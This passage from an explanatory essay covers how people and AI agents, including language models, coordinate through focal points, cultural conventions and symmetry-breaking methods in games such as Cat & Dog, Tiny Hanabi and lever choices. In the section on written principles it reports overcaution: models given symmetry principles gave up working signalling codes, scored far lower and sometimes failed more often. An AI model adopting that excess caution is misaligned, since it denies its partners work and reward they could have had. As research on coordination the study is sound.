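The researchers also measured agreement in a mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, adding the model lowered the score by 0.87, to about 1.31. If half the group is human, a random pair consists of two people a quarter of the time, two models a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. If *M* is the model's score with itself and *X* is the score for mixed pairs, then

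1.31 = 2.18/4 + *M*/4 + *X*/2.

*M* can't be much below 1, the score for random choice, so *X* can't be much above 1.03. GPT-oss-120B therefore matched people about as often as a random choice would have, or less often.

As in the study by Ballestero and colleagues, the basic prompt described the partner as another language model. Models often chose the first option because, they reasoned, another model would do the same. This would work if both partners saw the options in the same order, but the researchers shuffled them. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer did not help, because it often wrote a long argument and then took the first option anyway.

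A prompt about culture did help. It told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and asked it to choose what people from there would like. In the mixed groups, the loss from adding GPT-oss-120B shrank from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. But local knowledge could mislead the model. With this prompt and a high reasoning setting, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

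GPT-oss-120B did better with people when it could use distance as a cue. In a board game called the Bargaining Table, two players each choose which of them should get each disc on the board. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The researchers paired the model's choices with students' choices from an earlier experiment. The model and a student together earned about 61 points on average, compared with 51 for two students. A simple rule that gave each disc to the nearer player earned 66 with the same students.

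### Two codes that both seem natural

Inventing a signal is harder than choosing a word, because the partner also has to work out what the signal means. Hayler and colleagues tested this with Cat & Dog, the hidden-pet game that Hu and colleagues used to study off-belief learning. As before, Alice can end the game for 1 point or secure 5 by spending points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet. She can also signal with a light for free, after which a correct guess from Bob earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. In this version, Bob can also give up for 0.5 points.

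If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability *r*, using it is worth

10*r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 20*r* − 10.

This beats the safe 5 only when *r* is above 0.75. If Bob sees only the light, he should guess its meaning when he is more than 52.5% sure of it and otherwise take the 0.5 points.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that neither code was inherently better, but that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural convention was for "on" to mean the dog, since a light could serve as a warning. The two models therefore failed to coordinate.

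Gemini used its code consistently enough to succeed with a copy of itself. Some other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. In that case, it turned the light on whether it saw one animal or the other, apparently expecting the copy to understand.

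The researchers also had models write programs that played both roles. These programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with copies of themselves but −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Many put the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant the cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant the cat.

Agents that share a rule can still fail to coordinate if they read the game in different languages. Alphabetically, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two programs that both light the bulb for the alphabetically first animal would use opposite codes if one sorted the English names and the other the German ones.

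Newer models were not reliably better. In tests reported in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall only 6% to 11% of the time, far less often than GPT-5.2. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the removal rate rose from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. The makers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 have all released newer models since those tests.

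No humans played Cat & Dog, so its results don't show which code people would expect, or whether enough of them would expect the same one to make the light worth using. The evidence is better for Hint-Guess, the card game in which language models matched the human scores. Four models gave the hint people would expect whenever an exact copy, resemblance or exclusion was enough to identify the target. When the hint required both resemblance and exclusion, they gave the expected hint 94% of the time.

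The models could still make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed Grok 4.1 Fast a card marked 1C. Grok held two copies of that card but guessed 2A, because it had sorted both hands and matched the cards by position.

### When a label competes with the payoff

Players can earn more by relying on shared labels than by making the safe choice. In one version of the small game Tiny Hanabi, each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player can choose B, which earns 8 points if the second player responds sensibly. Alternatively, the first player can use A and C to signal which card they hold, which earns 10 if both players use the same code. The two opposite codes are equally good, so agents that ignore labels take the 8. If a misunderstanding earns nothing, signalling is better when the players are more than 80% likely to use the same code.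 Programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them used A for 1 and C for 2.

In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same habit lowers scores. Only the reverse code, with A for 2 and C for 1, earns 10 every time, so an agent that ignores alphabetical order has just one best plan to find. Some programs chose a code by the payoffs, while others followed the alphabet. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned safely.

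Hayler and colleagues designed two more games to test this conflict. In one, the best-paying lever gives 1.01, while another lever has a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best-paying lever, but those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. In the other game, Alice uses the letters A to D to tell Bob which of four numbered columns is active. Pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on pays 1, while a scrambled code pays 1.01. Claude Opus 4.5 used the alphabetical code in three of six runs. Most of the other models were also inconsistent, although any pair would have scored almost equally well with either code if both had used it.

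The lever game closely resembles the choice between a red lever and a structurally unique one, but it doesn't show which model would be a better partner for a person. Nearly all the students in Trento chose the unique circle when it paid the most, but none of the circles had a special label, and the difference in payoffs was proportionally ten times as large as in the lever game.

### Written principles and too much caution

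Hayler and colleagues also wrote instructions based on the same idea as other-play. They told a model to avoid any signalling code that it could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles that it could reverse. They tested these instructions in nine games, with each model playing a copy of itself. Coordination failed less often in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

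In Cat & Dog, both models now always earned the safe 5 points. So did every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, although each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games worked less reliably.

The principles also discouraged codes that would have worked. In the version of Tiny Hanabi where nearly all the programs had shared a code, the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8.

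The loss was even larger in a ten-round version of Cat & Dog that used coloured levers instead of animals. Players could learn what a signal meant from earlier rounds, as people did in Blume and colleagues' experiment with two meaningless symbols. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both models spent points to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. Grok gave up almost half its score to prevent a failure that had occurred in only 4% of its games without the principles.

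Caution could even make failures more common. In another game, two players had to cross a bridge that collapsed if they stayed on it together for too long. With the principles, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first.

An automated search produced a shorter principle, which is to choose actions that are reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this principle than with the hand-written one, but the shorter principle could still discourage a code that both players would have understood.

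Neither principle accounts for how many people already share a convention. When someone is asked to name the same flower as a stranger, answering "rose" is arbitrary, since "tulip" would work just as well if everyone said it. A model that followed the hand-written principle literally would have no reason to prefer "rose", even though 84% of the Americans who were trying to match chose it.

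## Whose conventions should an agent match?

An agent that learns people's favourite answers learns them from a particular group, and other groups may have different favourites or no clear favourite. If the agent can't tell which group its partner belongs to, it gets the best average result by following the most common choice overall. But this can serve the smaller group worse than choosing at random would.

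### India and the United States

Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes and earned money only if they chose the same one. According to a press release, *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), one outcome paid each player 30 cents, and each of the other two paid 50 cents to one player and 20 cents to the other.

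Most players chose the equal outcome, but players in India chose an unequal one more often than Americans did, sometimes even when it left them with the smaller share. Accepting the smaller share of 20 cents can be sensible, because it earns more on average than choosing the equal outcome if the partner is more than one and a half times as likely to hold out for 50 cents as to choose the equal outcome.

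American and Indian players predicted the choices of their own population more accurately than those of the other. They also matched more often and earned more with partners from their own population. Indian players wrongly expected Americans to choose unequal outcomes, and American players wrongly expected Indians to play as Americans did. An agent trained only on American games would make the same wrong prediction about Indian players.

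The equal split is the structurally unique option in this game, yet how often people choose it varies between countries.

### Different answers, or less agreement?

Two groups can each agree internally but on different answers. They can also differ in how much their members agree at all. If shares *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* of the two groups give answer *i*, the match rate for mixed pairs splits into two parts:

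Σ *pᵢqᵢ* = ½(Σ *pᵢ*² + Σ *qᵢ*²) − ½ Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)².

The first term on the right is the average of the two groups' internal match rates. The second is the loss from the groups favouring different answers. If everyone in both groups says heads, the loss is zero. If one group always says heads and the other always says tails, members of the same group always match, but mixed pairs never do.

Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020), in *Collectivism-individualism*, looked for such differences in a game without conflicting interests. They gave 93 students at Ariel University in Israel and 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences the kind of puzzle that Mehta and colleagues used, in which players assign each circle to one of two squares. The researchers compared each student only with others from the same university.

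Over ten boards, pairs of students matched 52% of the time in both Israel and China, but results on individual boards differed. On a symmetric board where none of the usual rules helped, Israeli students matched 74% of the time and Chinese students 49%, which is about chance. On a board with a circle halfway between the squares, Israeli students matched 34% of the time and Chinese students 48%. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the Chinese students coordinated better, since they did so on seven of the ten boards, but the nearly identical averages make that hard to accept.

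They suggest that the Israelis did well on the symmetric board because they tend to favour items on the right, as many Israeli students did in the grid problem. The Israelis matched 74% of the time with two possible answers, so about 85% of them must have chosen the same one. An agent that gave this answer would match about 85% of the Israelis and about half the Chinese students. The other answer would not have matched many more of the Chinese students, because they were split almost evenly.

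Culture may also affect whether people reach a convention at all. In earlier experiments, pairs who played together repeatedly almost always settled on an efficient, cooperative outcome, but all the participants were American university students. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a similar experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. The researchers suggest that cultures differ in whether people take a loss caused by someone else's move as an insult. If so, an agent that follows the best convention might still fail to coordinate with some partners after one early mismatch.

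### Evidence that culture matters less

In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) asked 199 people from 45 countries versions of Schelling's questions. They agreed less than Schelling's respondents on most questions, but much more than they would have by chance.

| Question | Schelling's respondents | International respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 86% | Heads, 69% |
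| A square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left, 59% | Upper left, 18% |
| Any positive number | 1, 40% | 7, 16% |
| A time to meet | Noon, nearly everyone | Noon, 30% |
| A meeting place on a map | Bridge, 88% | Bridge, 25% |
| $100 divided into two piles | 50/50, 88% | 50/50, 83% |

Abitbol found no significant differences between broad cultural groups, apart from a borderline one for the meeting time (*p* = 0.048), which could easily be due to chance given nine tests. Telling people their partner came from another culture also had no significant effect.

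This is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter. The participants were all English-speaking members of the TED Talks website, so they may have had more in common than their nationalities suggest, and dividing 199 people into several groups leaves few in each. The lower agreement doesn't show that culture matters either, because it could have other causes. Nobody was paid for matching, and in the grid question people had to remember their square and mark it on the next page.

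Children seem to consider a partner's culture by age five. In *Children's capacity to use cultural focal points in coordination problems*, Goldvicht-Bacon and Diesendruck asked 57 five-year-olds to hide a sticker where another child would look for it. The children were more likely to choose a box marked with a cue known in their own culture when the other child shared that culture. In a competitive version with 57 children, they were less likely to choose that box when the other child shared their culture.

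### Does it help to know the partner?

People who know each other well share more possible cues, but they have to agree on which one to use. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, tested this with 308 Swiss army officer candidates. Each candidate received a photograph of their partner, who was either a classmate from their four-week course or someone they were unlikely to have met. They then tried to match their partner's choice in six games.

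Closeness clearly helped in one game, where candidates could write down any year, but only in the first of two waves. In that wave, two candidates with close partners had a 43% chance of writing the same year, compared with 24% for two with distant partners. More of those with close partners wrote 2016, which was then the current year. In the second wave, the chances of a match were 38% with close partners and 39% with distant ones.

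In another game, candidates picked one of three pie slices. All three paid the same, and one was white. Closeness reduced agreement from 52% to 40% in the first wave and from 45% to 37% in the second. Closeness made little difference when candidates named a number or a town, or when the white slice paid less than the others.

These figures measure agreement among candidates in the same condition, not with the people in the photographs, and Gächter and colleagues caution that the pattern needs replication. The harm may arise because friends can think of more reasons to choose something other than the obvious option. An agent that knows a lot about its partner could have the same problem. To match its partner, the agent most needs to know what the partner would choose when paired with it.

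### Two groups and one agent

Suppose that 80% of group A choose X and the rest choose Y, while 70% of group B choose Y and the rest choose X. A fraction *a* of an agent's partners come from A. An agent tuned to A always chooses X and matches its partner with probability

0.8*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.5*a*.

An agent tuned to B always chooses Y and matches with probability 0.7 − 0.5*a*. An agent tuned to the pooled data chooses whichever option is more common overall, which is X when *a* is above 0.4. The last column of the table shows an agent that always knows its partner's group.

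| Partners from A | Tuned to A | Tuned to B | Tuned to pooled data | Knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 79% |
| 70% | 65% | 35% | 65% | 77% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 55% | 75% |
| 45% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 45% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% | 65% | 71% |

When 45% of its partners come from A, the pooled agent chooses X even though most come from B. Members of A agree with one another more than members of B do, so A has more influence on the total.

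When 90% of people come from A, the pooled agent scores 75% overall but matches only 30% of people from B. An agent that flipped a coin would match half of the people from B. If each person always makes the same choice, the 70% of people from B who choose Y never match the pooled agent.

With more than two options, a pooled agent can fail to match anyone in the minority group. Suppose the 30% of B who don't choose Y choose a third option, Z, instead of X. The pooled agent still chooses X, so it never matches anyone in B, yet its overall score is 72%. A designer who looks only at the overall score would probably not notice that the agent fails with B.

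An agent could instead choose X and Y in proportion to the pooled data. With 90% of partners from A, it would choose X 75% of the time and match 65% of A and 40% of B, for an average of 62.5%. In this example, only an agent that flips a coin can match at least half of both groups without knowing which group a partner belongs to. If an agent chooses X with probability *x*, it matches A with probability 0.2 + 0.6*x* and B with probability 0.7 − 0.4*x*. The match rate for A falls below 50% if *x* is less than one half, and the rate for B does if *x* is greater. Ignoring the labels therefore maximizes the match rate for the worse-served group but considerably reduces the average.

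### Ways of choosing

An agent that follows the majority's convention needs no information about individual partners. It also behaves the same way with everyone, so people who meet it repeatedly can learn what to expect. The main objection is that people in the minority have to do all the adapting.

The designer also has to decide whose majority counts. A dataset weights each group by how many records it supplied, which may not match the group's share of the agent's users. Hanabi agents trained on hanab.live games, for example, learn the conventions of one community. If 90% of the records come from group A but 70% of the users come from group B, an agent tuned to the records would match 45% of its users, while one tuned to group B would match 55%. Weighting the records by the expected users would fix this if the designer knows who they will be.

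Inferring a partner's group from context can help both groups if the clues are accurate enough. Suppose the agent guesses the group correctly with probability *c*, whichever group the partner is in, and then follows that group's favourite. With equal numbers from A and B, it does better on average than the pooled agent when *c* is above 60%. If 90% of partners come from A, *c* has to be above 93%, because the agent will mistake many members of A for members of B. But for members of B, any clue that is sometimes right is better than an agent that always chooses X. Whether to use an 80% accurate clue in this case therefore depends on how much the designer cares about the minority relative to the average.

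Asking is better when the task allows it. If the person truthfully says which option they will choose, the agent matches every time. With 90% of partners from A, this raises the expected reward by up to a quarter of the reward for a match, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than that. One-way messages greatly reduced failures in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, and people did much better with an instructed Hanabi agent after reading its instruction. But some tasks forbid questions or leave no time for them, and people can't always describe a habit they follow without thinking.

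An agent could avoid choosing between A and B by picking an option that needs no shared culture, if people picked it too. The equal division of $100 remained popular among Abitbol's international respondents. But it was less popular in India than in the United States, and most of the students in Trento didn't choose the unique circle when it paid everyone slightly less. A designer therefore has to test each group, and can't assume that an option is neutral between groups just because its description mentions no names or customs.

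### Does inferring a person's group stereotype them?

An agent that predicts someone's choices from their name, accent or nationality may attribute to them a habit they don't have. Even if it correctly identifies members of B and chooses Y, it fails to match 30% of them. Someone who grew up in one country and lives in another may know both conventions and use each with different people. *When in Rome* allowed for this by asking people to rate behaviour such as arriving late and try to give the same rating as either someone from their university or someone born in the same country.

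The students that Mizrahi and colleagues studied also varied widely within each country. Among the Chinese students, 47% mainly assigned circles to the nearer square and 36% mainly gave both squares equal numbers of circles. Among the Israelis, 28% consistently favoured the nearer square and 37% consistently favoured equal numbers, while most of the others were less consistent. An agent could not have reliably predicted which rule a student would use from their country alone.

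Language models also risk reinforcing stereotypes, as they did in earlier research cited by *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. That paper's own prompt about culture sometimes misled a model, as with the Nottingham football victory.

One reply is that refusing to infer anything doesn't make an agent neutral, since the pooled agent treats every member of B as if they belonged to A. This reply supports paying attention to differences between people, but the agent can do that by looking at what a person does, without guessing anyone's nationality.

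Mizrahi and colleagues' results give some support to this approach. A model based on how often each student used each rule explained 89.8% of the variation in how well the students coordinated. Adding their country raised this to 90.3% and reduced the average error from 0.039 to 0.033. The researchers recommend considering culture when building agents to coordinate with people, though they did not build such an agent. Their model predicted how often students would match others, not which option they would choose, and they measured the students' habits largely on the same boards they used to measure coordination.

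An agent that learns from behaviour can be slow to match people in the minority. Suppose 90% of partners come from A, and each choice a person makes in a series of similar problems depends only on their group's percentages. An agent that starts with X should switch to Y only after the partner chooses Y three times in a row, since members of A sometimes choose Y too. By then it has failed to match three times. If a clue that is 80% accurate first suggests that the partner belongs to B, the agent should still start with X, but switch after a single Y. Used this way, a clue about the person's group never decides the agent's choice by itself, and the person's own choices soon outweigh it.

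## When should an agent follow salience and when should it stay symmetric?

In the painted lever game, an agent should pull the red lever if enough of its partners are people who favour red, and the 0.9 lever if enough of them are agents that ignore the paint. With plausible numbers, red becomes the better choice when about 60% of partners are people. The answer changes if the agent can learn something about its partner first, or if many designers have to agree on one rule.

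### A mixed crowd of partners

Suppose a fraction *h* of an agent's partners are people, who pull the red lever with probability 0.7, the 0.9 lever with probability 0.1, and a plain lever otherwise. The rest are symmetric agents, which always pull the 0.9 lever. These rates are made up, though 0.1 is close to the 13.5% of students in Trento who chose the unique circle when it paid slightly less.

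Red earns 0.7*h* on average. The odd lever earns

0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.09*h* = 0.9 − 0.81*h*.

The two levers earn the same on average when *h* is 0.9/1.51, or about 0.60. At that point, either earns about 0.42, while an agent that could tell people from symmetric agents would earn 0.78. Near this threshold, an agent gains far more from finding out whether its partner is a person than from picking the better lever without knowing.

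More generally, if people pull red with probability *s* and the odd lever with probability *u*, and the odd lever pays *x*, red is better when

*h* > *x* / [*s* + *x*(1 − *u*)].

The table gives this threshold with *u* fixed at 0.1.

| People who pull red | Odd lever pays 0.9 | Odd lever pays 0.5 | Odd lever pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 37% | 19% |
| 70% | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 69% | 53% | 29% |
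| 30% | 81% | 67% | 42% |

A weak label can be worth following if the alternative offers little reward. If the odd lever's reward is only 0.2, red is the better choice with a crowd that is half human, even if just 30% of the people pull red.

A penalty for mismatching changes the threshold little. If every mismatch subtracts *c* from the payoff, the threshold becomes (0.9 + *c*)/(1.51 + 1.6*c*), which never rises above 62.5%, because either lever can lead to a mismatch. But a penalty can make it better to pull neither lever. When *c* is 1, an agent with that option should take it if between 53% and 71% of its partners are people.

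The 0.9 lever gives a reward only if the partner also chooses it. Some tasks offer an option that works whatever the partner does, such as slowing down in Treutlein and colleagues' example of robots that might collide. If a match is worth 1, the safe option is worth *x* and a mismatch carries a penalty of *c*, an agent should rely on a convention only when the chance that its partner shares it is above (*x* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With a safe option worth 0.5, that threshold is 50% with no penalty, 75% with a penalty of 1 and 95% with a penalty of 10. Penalties matter much more in these tasks because the agent can avoid them.

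### Best response or common rule?

So far, the partners' behaviour has been fixed, and the agent has had to find the best response to it. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that coordinating with people would be this same problem if we could predict them accurately. They asked instead which training method many designers should adopt for games that nobody has seen yet. In that case, the partners include agents trained with whatever method the designers choose.

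This can reverse the answer in the painted lever game. If every designer's agent pulls red, an agent earns 0.7 on average with people and 1 with other agents, or 1 − 0.3*h* overall, where *h* is the share of partners who are people. If every agent pulls the odd lever, the average is 0.9 − 0.81*h*, which is lower for any *h*. When half of all partners are people and every agent pulls the odd lever, the designers would each earn 0.85 if they all switched to red, but a designer who switched alone would earn 0.35 instead of 0.495.

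A shared rule of pulling the red lever also works only if the agents reliably notice the paint. Suppose each agent notices it with probability *d*, independently of the others, and pulls the odd lever when it doesn't. Two such agents earn *d*² + 0.9(1 − *d*)² on average, which exceeds 0.9 only if *d* is above about 0.95. If half the partners are people, a *d* of 0.63 is enough. Designers whose agents mostly meet other agents therefore have good reason to have their agents ignore labels that some agents might miss.

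Muglich and colleagues add that a common rule for zero-shot coordination can't be tailored to one game. Otherwise, designers could choose a set of relabellings that leaves one favourite policy unchanged, and every agent would learn that policy. This excludes "Pull the red lever" but allows a general rule such as "Use the label that most people notice", although the designers would still need the same idea of what people notice.

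A rule can also prepare agents for too many kinds of partner. Other-play is the same as self-play when it uses no relabellings, but when it allows every conceivable rearrangement of policies, including those that turn good play into bad, it produces the best response to a partner who acts at random.

The two goals can conflict in driving. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that both yield get stuck.

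### Training with many ways of breaking ties

A designer who doesn't know which convention a partner will use can train an agent to recognise several. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, start with a set of partners that each have a fixed convention. At the start of every training game, the program picks one partner and a random symmetry φ, and uses φ to relabel what the new agent sees and does. A partner that always pulls lever 4 then looks like one that always pulls lever 7. The agent π_A learns to maximise

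E_{π_j, φ} *J*(φ(π_A), π_j),

where π_j is the partner's policy. Other-play uses the same relabellings to discourage arbitrary choices. Here, the partners keep making them, and the agent learns to work out which choice it is facing.

Hammond and colleagues first tested this in a two-round game with ten equal levers, where each player sees the other's choice after the first round. They trained agents with five partners, each of which always pulled its own assigned lever, and tested them with partners covering all ten. Agents trained as an ordinary best response scored 1.2 in training but 0.6 in the test, because they had never learned to follow a partner to the other five levers. Agents trained with relabelling scored 1.1 in both, matching their partner one time in ten in the first round and always in the second.

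The Hanabi experiments used existing agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) or independent Q-learning, and tested the new agents with partners held out of training.

| Training partners | SAD, ordinary | SAD, relabelled | Q-learning, ordinary | Q-learning, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| All but two | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

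Relabelling helped in every case. Six relabelled SAD partners were about as useful as eleven ordinary ones. Agents trained with six relabelled SAD partners also did better with other-play agents, which they had never played with, scoring 17.72 instead of 15.69.

However, the new agents did worse with off-belief agents. In the relabelled training, colour hints could set off almost any response, so the new agents learned to give fewer of them. Off-belief agents understand those hints and rely on them, and they know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play.

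Before training, a designer can check whether relabelling is likely to help by measuring how much it changes the scores of partner pairs. The change was large for the SAD and Q-learning agents and small for other-play and off-belief agents. When Hammond and colleagues trained with other-play partners, relabelling made no significant difference (19.39 versus 19.27). It would probably add little with H-Group players either, because their standard conventions already treat the colours alike.

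Relabelling also discards what the designer knows about which convention is common. In the two-round lever game, suppose 70% of people pull the red lever first and everyone repeats their first choice. An agent that starts with red and then copies its partner's first choice scores 1.7 on average, while one trained to expect every lever equally often scores 1.1.

### Partners who can change conventions

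Later methods vary more than just the labels. *ROTATE* (2025) generates training partners that expose weaknesses in the agent, and an analysis of those partners found seven distinct conventions. Its training objective also discourages partners from sabotaging an agent that doesn't know their private code.

When a partner can also adapt, an agent that always follows may settle for a poor convention. To address this, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, first train agents by self-play and group them by how well they score with one another, treating each group as a convention. They then train adaptable partners, each of which can follow some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptable partners, so it has to find out what each partner can do.

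The agent learned to try a better convention first and give way if its partner didn't follow. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the worst convention, it kept trying for three to six rounds, while most other methods gave in within three. When some conventions had higher rewards than others, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with adaptable partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. The losses were sometimes larger, as in one version of a manufacturing game, where their better variant scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best alternative scored 81.3.

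Trying to lead is worthwhile only if the extra reward from the better convention outweighs the loss from trying to switch. Suppose two players are matching on the 0.9 lever and one tries red. The mismatch forfeits a reward of 0.9, and a successful switch adds 0.1 in each later round. Even if the partner is certain to follow after one miss, the attempt yields a net gain only if more than nine rounds remain afterward. If the partner has a 50% chance of following, more than eighteen must remain.

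Sriraman and colleagues object to other-play as a model for working with people, because people often base conventions on their circumstances and past interactions. The choices in Trento support this objection. But *ConventionPlay* has only been tested with artificial partners, so it doesn't show that people would follow an agent's lead or put up with being contradicted for several rounds.

### Using a label once it is known to be shared

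A designer could combine the two approaches by having the agent treat options alike until it has evidence that its partner shares a label or convention, then follow that label or convention. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* comes close to this, since its agents ignore colours and positions but use what their partner is attending to. In its five-card game, agents needed both other-play and information about their partner's attention to coordinate with strangers. Agents trained without other-play matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance level with strangers. Agents also did no better than chance with strangers when they couldn't see their partner's attention or weren't trained to direct attention to the cards.

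The method also helped in longer tasks. In a simplified kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, separately trained agents scored 132.2 with the method and 116.8 with other-play alone, though the uncertainty in the second figure is large. The cooks could see the same part of the kitchen for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often they could use the signal.

An agent deciding how much evidence to wait for can consider how much each hint raises the chance that its partner knows a convention. Suppose a Hanabi agent starts with a 20% estimate that a new partner knows the convention. Partners who know it always give the hint it calls for, and the others happen to give that hint half the time. The estimate rises to 33% after one such hint, 50% after two and 67% after three.

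Whether 67% is enough depends on the risk. In Fukushima and Puphal's hanab.live data, plays of an unhinted card after a colour hint to another card succeeded 94% of the time, compared with about 30% expected from the hints' literal content. If *q* is the chance that the partner shares the convention, a similar play succeeds with probability of roughly 0.30 + 0.64*q*. If a failed play loses twice as much as a successful one gains, the play is worthwhile when *q* is above about 57%, so the agent should start making such plays after the third hint.

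The agent will still sometimes rely on a convention that its partner lacks. A third of the partners who reach this point gave the right hints by luck, and the play fails with them about 70% of the time. Waiting for more hints reduces this risk, but an agent that demanded certainty would never use the convention.

The combined rule does worse when a partner expects the convention from the start. In the H-Group finesse, for example, the team loses a life if Bob waits for more evidence instead of acting on Alice's first hint. Watching the partner can't prevent this mistake, but knowing where the game is played might. On hanab.live, an agent should start with an estimate much higher than 20%, perhaps high enough to use the convention immediately.

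Two agents that both follow the combined rule can also fail to match. Suppose one pulls red and the other the odd lever, and each takes the other's choice as evidence of what its partner prefers. If both switch, they miss again, and they could keep swapping indefinitely. If each switches with probability one half instead, they have an even chance of matching in each round.

### Which mistake is worse?

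Hayler and colleagues would rather an agent miss a chance to use a convention than rely on one its partner lacks, because the second mistake can be catastrophic. They hold this view even though they found that excessive caution lowered language models' scores. They add that off-belief learning has a similar weakness, since it would discard a convention that two players had just established.

Staying symmetric makes sense when a safe option exists and a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. The best argument for symmetry more generally is that a designer often can't know who an agent will meet, what language its partners will use, or which labels their sensors will pick up. A method that ignores labels needs no data about any of this and works the same way in a new game.

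But ignoring labels is only safe if there is something else to coordinate on. With a hundred equivalent options, a symmetric agent would match its partner about once in a hundred games. If its partners are people and one option is known to be popular with them, an agent that ignores labels to avoid mismatches gives up nearly all of the reward and still fails to match in almost every game.
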